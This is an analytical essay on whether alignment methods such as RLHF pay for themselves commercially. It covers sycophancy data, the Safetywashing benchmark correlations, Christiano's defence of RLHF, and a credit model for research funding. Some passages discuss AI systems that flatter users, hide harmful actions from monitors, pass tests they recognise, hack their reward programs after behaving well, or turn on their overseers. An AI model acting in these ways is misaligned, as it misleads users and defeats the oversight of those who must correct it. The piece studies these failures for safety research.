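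The table gives the probability that the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus the probability that it agreed less, in percentage points. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's preference data from crowdworkers. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public who compare two models' answers to their own questions. Community Alignment asked people in five countries to choose among four responses.

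| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. Both findings are evidence against the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people always prefer agreement.

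The evidence is less reassuring about markets. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the most like a market, because its voters ask their own questions and pick whichever answer they like. Its voters also favoured agreement most strongly when someone's moral or interpersonal claim was wrong. As the stakes rose from low to high, their overall preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points, while among Anthropic's crowdworkers it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. Asking different people or changing the question can therefore remove much of the bias, but a company that only counts its customers' votes is likely to keep it.

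Even a modest bias can grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the effect from the standard RLHF objective. In a simplified version, a model agrees with a user's false belief in a share p of its responses. The reward model scores every agreeing response d points above every correcting one, and k measures how strongly training pursues the reward. After training, the share is

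p′ = p e^(kd) / (p e^(kd) + 1 − p)

If kd is 0.5, a model that agreed half the time now agrees 62% of the time. If kd is 2, it agrees 88% of the time, and a model that was nearly sure of the facts and agreed only 1% of the time now agrees 7% of the time. Real scores vary from response to response, so under strong training a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase agreement even when agreeing responses score lower on average.

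Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models have this bias, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the response that a given reward model scored highest out of many made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

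They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief, and in the simplified version the penalty equals d. They haven't tested this correction in training. Applying it requires someone who knows that the belief is false and can detect that the response agrees with it, and a thumbs-up doesn't provide either piece of information.

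### Safetywashing

People also prefer capable models, so it is easy to mistake a capability gain for better alignment. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. To find where this could happen, the paper measures how closely scores on common safety benchmarks correlate with general capability.

They began with a grid of the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because its scores were more spread out. Then they looked for the single weighted sum of the columns that differed most from model to model, which statisticians call the first principal component. If B is the rescaled grid and v is the list of weights, scaled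 to length 1, the capability scores are

c = Bv

This one number per model accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the whole grid. A model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the rest.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, which they scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. This correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and the team counted anything below 0.40 as low.

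| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, judged by a language model | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Votes from users | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
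| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to jailbreak prompts written by people | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing" (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it studied correlated strongly with general capability. These included MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the benchmarks closest to commercial success, whose scores also rose with training compute. Sycophancy got worse in more capable models. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a better "alignment" score based on users' votes, and release a model more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

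A calibration measure can track accuracy because of how it is calculated. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence scores 0.09. One that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% scores 0.24, which is worse, although both are perfectly calibrated. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

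A safety property can matter even if it improves with general capability. A patient who asks about a drug is safer with a model that knows the correct dose, however the model came to know it. Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They write that if a benchmark measures a real safety property and its scores rise with capability, the property will probably improve as models do. They conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that will not improve by themselves, and that developers shouldn't claim credit for safety gains that came from scale. They add that overall risk can rise even while truthfulness improves, because a more capable model is also more useful for making weapons.

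A comparison across models also can't evaluate a particular method. If a method makes one model more truthful and leaves its capability unchanged, it has made that model safer, even if more capable models tend to be more truthful across the industry. Ren and colleagues considered asking researchers to hold the model constant, but thought that people would ignore this norm once a benchmark became popular. Their concern is a good reason to distrust a developer's ranking of models, but it doesn't undermine a controlled experiment. A low correlation between a benchmark and capability also doesn't show that the benchmark measures safety well.

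The exact correlations were measured on models from 2024 or earlier and may have changed as developers trained against particular problems. Other work supports some of the pattern. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues also found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, which agrees with OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

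### The objection that RLHF hides misalignment

The most serious objection to using commercial success as evidence is that RLHF only trains models to avoid misbehaviour people can recognise, which a commenter raised against the 2024 argument for a negative alignment tax. A model gets the same reward for behaving well as for misbehaving in a way the labeller won't recognise, so the objection applies even when customers are attentive.

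Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 100 harmful actions per million tasks before RLHF, and that people could recognise 80 of them. During training, the agent stops taking 60 of the 80 and learns to carry out the other 20 in a form nobody recognises. It now takes 40 harmful actions, all hidden. If nobody was monitoring the agent, harmful actions have fallen from 100 to 40. But if a monitor was already blocking every recognisable action, the number getting through has doubled from 20 to 40. In both cases, customers see no misbehaviour after training. They would also see none if the agent had stopped all 80, so we can't tell from their satisfaction whether it stopped the recognisable actions or hid some of them.

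The reply to that commenter was that current models would behave worse without RLHF. This holds for harms such as a recipe for anthrax, where the harm lies in the text itself. A model that doesn't provide the recipe avoids that harm, whatever is going on inside the network. The reply is also supported by OpenAI's account that GPT-4o's primary reward signal had been restraining sycophancy. Many users like sycophancy, so training with rewards can suppress a fault that the market would encourage.

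The reply is much weaker for harms that depend on what people fail to see, such as a backdoor in a program. If the objection is right, a model will behave well where people can see it, so good visible behaviour isn't evidence against the objection. OpenAI's 2025 experiments, which penalised models for incriminating thoughts, showed that training can also produce concealment. But ordinary RLHF grades finished answers, not the reasoning, so the experiments don't show how common concealment is in released models.

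Navaie warns that passing a safety test may itself be evidence of deception. This is true only if deceptive models pass more often than honest ones. They could, because a deceptive model that recognises the test will try hard to pass, while an honest one sometimes makes mistakes. If deceptive models pass 99% of the time and honest ones 95%, a pass is weak evidence of deception. If the model can't recognise the test, the deceptive pass rate might fall to 40%. A pass would then be evidence of honesty, because honest models would be more than twice as likely to pass.

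The objection therefore doesn't establish that RLHF has made today's models more dangerous overall, but it does mean that neither sales nor good conduct in ordinary use can rule out the failures it describes. Better evidence would come from tests that a model can't recognise as tests, model reasoning that developers haven't graded, and outside checks of the results. Outside checks seem to be scarce. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or red-team test of its main claim. He coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

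## Whether alignment research deserves credit for methods the market adopted

Better evidence might one day show that RLHF makes models safer. The researchers who developed it could still have done little to reduce the risk from AI, because companies might have found the method without them, and because a more useful model draws money and people into AI development. Their credit is the difference between two histories, the real one and one in which they didn't do the research:

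credit = risk without the research − risk with it

Research gets positive credit if it lowered risk, meaning the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the research, so people who disagree about credit disagree about whether the method reduced a risk that matters, whether others would have developed it anyway, whether it helps with harder alignment problems later, and how much it sped up AI development.

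A simple model combines the four. Let b be the reduction in risk from using the method, h the further reduction from later research that builds on it, and a the risk that faster AI development adds by leaving people less time to prepare. If q is the probability that somebody else would have produced the same method at about the same time, the expected credit is

credit = (1 − q) × (b + h − a)

The table uses invented numbers, in percentage points of risk. Customers like the method equally well in every row.

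| Case | b | h | a | q | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The method prevents dangerous failures and helps later research | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0% | +0.5 |
| The same, but others would probably have developed it | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 80% | +0.1 |
| It fixes only faults that pose no catastrophic risk | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0% | 0 |
| It also helps later research less and speeds up AI more | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0% | −0.2 |
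| The same, but others would probably have developed it | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 80% | −0.04 |

A higher q moves the credit towards zero but never changes its sign. Researchers who excuse a speed-up by saying that someone else would have caused it must therefore discount the benefits as well. The exception is when others would have done only the profitable part of the work. For example, a company might have built RLHF to sell a chatbot without ever studying how such training fails.

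### Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF

In 2023 Christiano defended the RLHF work he did at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to train it towards actions that people rate highly. The people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, would rate each action by how much they expect to like its consequences. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge, and because a system might behave well until it can overpower its overseers, then turn on them too quickly for anyone to respond.

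The remedies he had in mind also depended on learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on such judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail. He worked on RLHF to make research on the remedies possible and to persuade others that this research was worthwhile.

The method took several years to reach commercial use. Dario Amodei, then Christiano's manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people instead of simulated feedback. Christiano hoped to have a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but an early prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished the first version in 2019. Christiano later took over that team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of its members then began the work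 that led to InstructGPT.

In the model's terms, his case for positive credit depends mostly on h. If nobody has implemented RLHF, few people will listen to a warning that it will eventually fail in some exotic way, and nobody can test the warning. Several more ambitious proposals use the same machinery, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He also thought that alignment researchers needed practice at turning ideas into working systems, and that a field that avoided every problem whose solution might be useful would be bad at engineering when it mattered.

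The objection he himself found most compelling was that safety researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and spent the time on methods that suit small models. Most of the follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and underestimated the size needed by about two orders of magnitude.

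Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models made him one of the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not one of the top ten. He estimated that it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He calls these wild guesses, but the two estimates are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. His general reason for thinking the effect was small is that safety researchers are a small share of the people working on AI and aren't trying to accelerate it.

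He also argued that holding RLHF back would have had a downside, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more abruptly once they noticed their mistake. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous kind, so a sudden jump would leave less time for it. This argument does not depend on RLHF itself being safe.

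Christiano wants each RLHF project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure, since he does not treat all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. His examples of such failures include problems too rare to show up in the training data, questions whose answers human judges can't easily check, and cases where a model seems to have information that it doesn't give its users. Customers would rarely notice these, so a company has less reason to fix them than to fix a chatbot that ignores instructions.

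### How much RLHF sped up AI development

The most detailed criticism of Christiano's defence came from a commenter who thought he had badly underestimated the effect of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched about two months earlier. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities research, partly because it had set off an arms race between Microsoft and Google. The commenter put most of the blame on RLHF, arguing that little else separated ChatGPT from GPT-3.

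Christiano replied that they differed in many other ways. The underlying model was more capable, OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users, and ordinary people could try it much more easily. He had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model tuned on demonstrations and one tuned with RLHF that suggested only a modest difference. He thought a chatbot trained on examples of good dialogue would have had much the same effect. He also argued that people hadn't noticed how good language models were, and would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

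The two disagreed less about the amount of investment than it first appeared. The critic assumed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion meant an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano could accept that figure and guessed that such an increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He guessed one to four weeks for the whole ChatGPT release.

The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. The critic argued that money that followed ChatGPT would be aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment is, and saw some chance that the race between companies had made a much larger difference. Another commenter thought the investment totals were inflated and guessed that the major companies would together spend closer to $50 billion, in which case an extra $10 billion would be a 20% increase.

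Whether these weeks matter depends on how much safer an extra year would make people. Suppose losing a year of preparation adds one percentage point to the risk. Losing four days would then add about 0.01 points. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. If the total effect is 12 weeks, half is six weeks, which would add about 0.12 points. Part of the gap between these figures arises because the first covers one researcher's work and the second covers everybody's work on RLHF. A moderately useful line of follow-up research could outweigh even the larger increase in risk.

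Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, is weak evidence for either side. In February 2023 it behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable, and outside observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If they were right, RLHF might be what makes a chatbot commercially viable. But one commenter pointed out that Sydney also repeated itself far more than other models trained without RLHF, so Microsoft may simply have used poor training data.

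Another comment suggested that RLHF improves a model's good responses only modestly but prevents many bad ones, and that companies worry mainly about the bad ones when deciding whether to launch a product. This would explain why Christiano saw a small difference in side-by-side comparisons while the critic saw a large commercial effect. It would also mean that harmlessness training, which makes models seem less helpful to crowdworkers, did much to make chatbots fit to sell. The safety part of RLHF would then have caused some of the speed-up.

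### Whether others would have built it

Christiano thought companies would have developed RLHF or a cruder substitute as soon as they needed it. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and used RLHF or something equally good. The critic was unconvinced because Schulman cared about safety too. Better evidence would be an RLHF team at a company with no connection to Christiano. The only capabilities-focused laboratory the critic knew to have such a team was Anthropic, and many of its researchers had come from OpenAI. DeepMind was also using human feedback by 2022, but Irving had moved there from OpenAI.

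The critic also noted that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without a rival doing the same. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens the point. But by 2021 the FLAN and T0 teams had trained models to follow instructions for reasons unrelated to alignment, and a company could have improved on their results by adding its own customers' requests. It therefore seems likely that a substitute would have appeared without alignment research, perhaps a year or two later and somewhat worse.

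Some defenders of RLHF research had earlier told the critic that the work might well not happen without them. After ChatGPT, the defence was that others would have done it anyway. Christiano said he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF, and that having it earlier was valuable because researchers could start on the next problem. That answer is consistent, but it makes his credit depend on what researchers did with the extra time. They got realistic examples of sycophancy and of models exploiting a reward model, which are hard to study without RLHF, but they got less from debate and similar methods, which were not yet ready.

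### Profitable methods that companies have overlooked

For the people who developed RLHF for safety, its commercial success was an accident. Others want researchers to look for such successes deliberately. Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, has promoted the idea of an "alignment windfall", an investment that a company expects both to help align transformative AI and to improve its bottom line within three to 12 months. The improvement is measured against the company's own profit without the investment, so a windfall can still leave the company behind a rival that spent the same money on something more profitable.

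Elicit argues that startups search for profitable ideas by trying many things, taking risks and dropping whatever doesn't make money, so they will tend to drop costly safety measures too. But they can only choose among ideas they know about. Most plan only a month or two ahead, and a company that finds a very profitable idea has a reason to keep it secret. Academics have more freedom to explore but often lack the computing power. Someone who discovers a safe and profitable method and publicises it can therefore change what companies build without persuading them to care about safety.

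RLHF is one of Elicit's examples. Nathan Labenz, a volunteer who tested an early version of GPT-4 trained only to be helpful, found it totally amoral. At one point it suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow down AI progress. OpenAI would have had trouble selling that model, however helpful it was. Harmlessness training may have a negative tax even compared with a helpful-only model, if we measure the tax by the developer's profit and a scandal would be expensive. We can't tell from one tester's account how large this effect is, and it covers only the kind of misconduct that would make the news.

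Elicit offers its own product as a better example. It uses factored cognition, breaking a task into small steps that people can check and then combining the results. For common research tasks, the steps follow established procedures such as those for systematic reviews. Elicit's users stake their reputations on the answers, so the company can sell accuracy and transparency. Factored cognition is plausibly a windfall for a company with such customers, but less clearly one for a general-purpose developer. DeepSeek got R1 to reason well by rewarding mainly its final answers, and a customer who wants a program that works may not pay extra for checkable steps.

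The more profitable a method is, the more likely it is that somebody else would have found it, so alignment research tends to deserve less credit for commercially successful methods. It deserves the most credit for profitable methods that companies would have kept overlooking. RLHF before 2017 fits this description fairly well, because most researchers had dismissed the general approach.

A commenter on the 2024 argument for a negative tax suggested another candidate, training models on large synthetic datasets that show AI systems acting on human values. The commenter thought companies would accept this because they wanted synthetic data anyway. Tice and colleagues did something similar when they trained models on invented documents about well-behaved AI, but this slightly lowered capability scores. A developer would still need a reason to prefer such data to synthetic data chosen for capability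 alone.

Supporters of a negative tax called the notion speculative in 2024 but have since grown more confident. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, published in February 2025, argues that alignment research is "likely actually key to maintaining a competitive edge" and compares it to renewable energy. The comparison works less well for hidden faults than for those that make a product unreliable. A customer who buys solar power gets both electricity and lower emissions, but a customer who buys a model that follows instructions may not get one that behaves well when nobody is monitoring it.

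### Side effects on capabilities

In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a nearly opposite rule, that safety research should have minimal side effects on general capabilities. Companies already spend heavily on making models more capable, so a safety researcher who also improves capabilities adds little and may shorten the time left for safety work. Applied strictly, the rule would have counted against RLHF and most other methods with a negative alignment tax, because companies adopt these methods for their usefulness.

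The rule can reject a better project in favour of a worse one. Suppose one project reduces risk by 0.4 points but adds 0.1 by speeding up AI, while another reduces it by 0.05 and adds nothing. If nobody else would do either, the first earns six times as much credit, but only the second satisfies the rule. But researchers have to estimate the side effects of their own work and have good reasons to want a low estimate, so a strict rule helps by giving them less room to fool themselves.

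Research meant to expose a danger can have side effects. Christiano wants people to build small laboratory examples of AI systems that turn on their overseers. A commenter imagined this going wrong for a researcher whose agent learns to hack the program that gives it rewards. The researcher stops it by adding a check for obvious attempts. A colleague objects that future systems will explore their surroundings and pick up dangerous knowledge without any obvious attempt, so the two of them reward the agent for exploring. It behaves well for a long time and then hacks the program in a single episode.

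The two researchers have produced a vivid warning and shown that rewarding exploration makes an agent more capable. Christiano replied that such experiments don't need to give a weak system new abilities, only the same motive as a strong one. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from weak agents overpowering weak overseers. The commenter doubted that the lessons would apply to a dangerous agent unless the weak one had acquired its abilities in much the same way.

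Both camps can appeal to differential technological development, Nick Bostrom's principle that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risk. Rosenblatt and his co-authors describe the search for a negative tax as similar in spirit. Christiano's older idea of improving easily aligned algorithms until they perform as well as other algorithms would also change which technology advances faster.

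Bostrom's principle doesn't settle the dispute. In the earlier example, a training method brought a friendly system three years closer and a dangerous one two years closer. Supporters of windfalls can say that the method helped the friendly system more. Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule still counts against the method, because it leaves two years less for laws, international agreements and safety research that doesn't use it. Bostrom's principle recommends slowing the dangerous technology as well as speeding up the safe one, but this method speeds up both.

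### What alignment researchers told a survey

Most alignment researchers seem to reject the strictest version of the rule. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported the views of about 125 of them. According to *The case for a negative alignment tax*, about 70% somewhat or strongly disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done", and about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capabilities work.

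The wording makes the result hard to use. As a commenter pointed out, "some probability" can be extremely low, and the statement doesn't specify how large the advance would be. Someone who would stop any project with a 5% chance of a major advance could still oppose banning those with a one-in-a-million chance. "Mutually exclusive" is just as extreme, because a single project that served both goals would refute it. The commenter thought few people would agree with either statement except to signal allegiance. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer account that also covers the effective altruism community, notes that two respondents found these questions unclear.

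Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents answered this way because capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment researchers don't expect their own work to add much to it. That resembles Christiano's view and would fit another result, that more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. But the survey recorded only whether people agreed with the two statements, so the explanation is a guess. The respondents were also judging work like their own, so they might be expected to oppose a ban that could cover much of it.

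Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all their survey respondents through posts on two online forums. One reader who abandoned the survey suspected that it would attract junior people with time to spare. The reply was that about 80% of the alignment respondents had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and other well-known organisations. These details make the sample more credible, but they don't make it representative. A better survey would describe specific projects, state their benefits and speed-ups, and ask which ones should go ahead.

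### Whether a profitable method needs safety funding

If companies want aligned systems because they are more useful, donors may have less reason to fund alignment research. *Alignment and capabilities*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this as a reason to doubt that the field is neglected. One reply accepts that alignment research counts as capabilities research if "capabilities" means anything that makes AI more desirable to a person or company. But it argues that alignment would be a very small part of capabilities research, so heavy spending on capabilities as a whole is weak evidence of how much goes to alignment.

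A funder can use the credit model to choose which of two projects should get a $2 million grant. Suppose one project is profitable and would reduce risk by 0.5 points after subtracting its side effects, but there is only a 10% chance that nobody else would fund it in time. Its expected credit is 0.05 points. The other project is unprofitable and would reduce risk by 0.1 points, with a 90% chance that nobody else would fund it, so its expected credit is 0.09 points. The grant is better spent on the unprofitable project unless the chance that nobody else would fund the profitable one is above 18%.

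That chance is highest before anyone knows the method will make money. OpenAI's safety researchers worked on RLHF for years before it reached a product, and a company looking for profit within 12 months would probably have stopped sooner. Early safety funding can make sense for such work, but the reason for it disappears once customers are paying. Investors can also take over then, whereas donors can't count on them to fund research into failures that customers never see.

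One forum commenter argued that capabilities researchers should develop RLHF, since they need it for their products, and safety researchers should work on the problems RLHF won't solve. Another thought this went too far, because safety researchers may try versions of RLHF that companies wouldn't, such as Redwood Research's attempt to make a reward model's error rate extremely low. A product can have a small error rate that would be unacceptable in a system able to cause a catastrophe. So funders can support the last part of a method's development even after the market has paid for the rest.

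After Anthropic transferred staff to safety work in 2026, outside funders can no longer assume that companies will neglect all safety work that delays a product. But Amodei, who had encouraged Christiano's first experiments with human feedback, now also wanted companies to slow the growth of capabilities. A method that companies adopt because it improves their products does nothing to slow that growth, and may make slowing it harder by giving every company a better product to compete with. Funders who agree with Amodei have a reason to pay for work that no customer will buy, including outside checks on developers' safety claims and research on how to verify an agreement to slow down.
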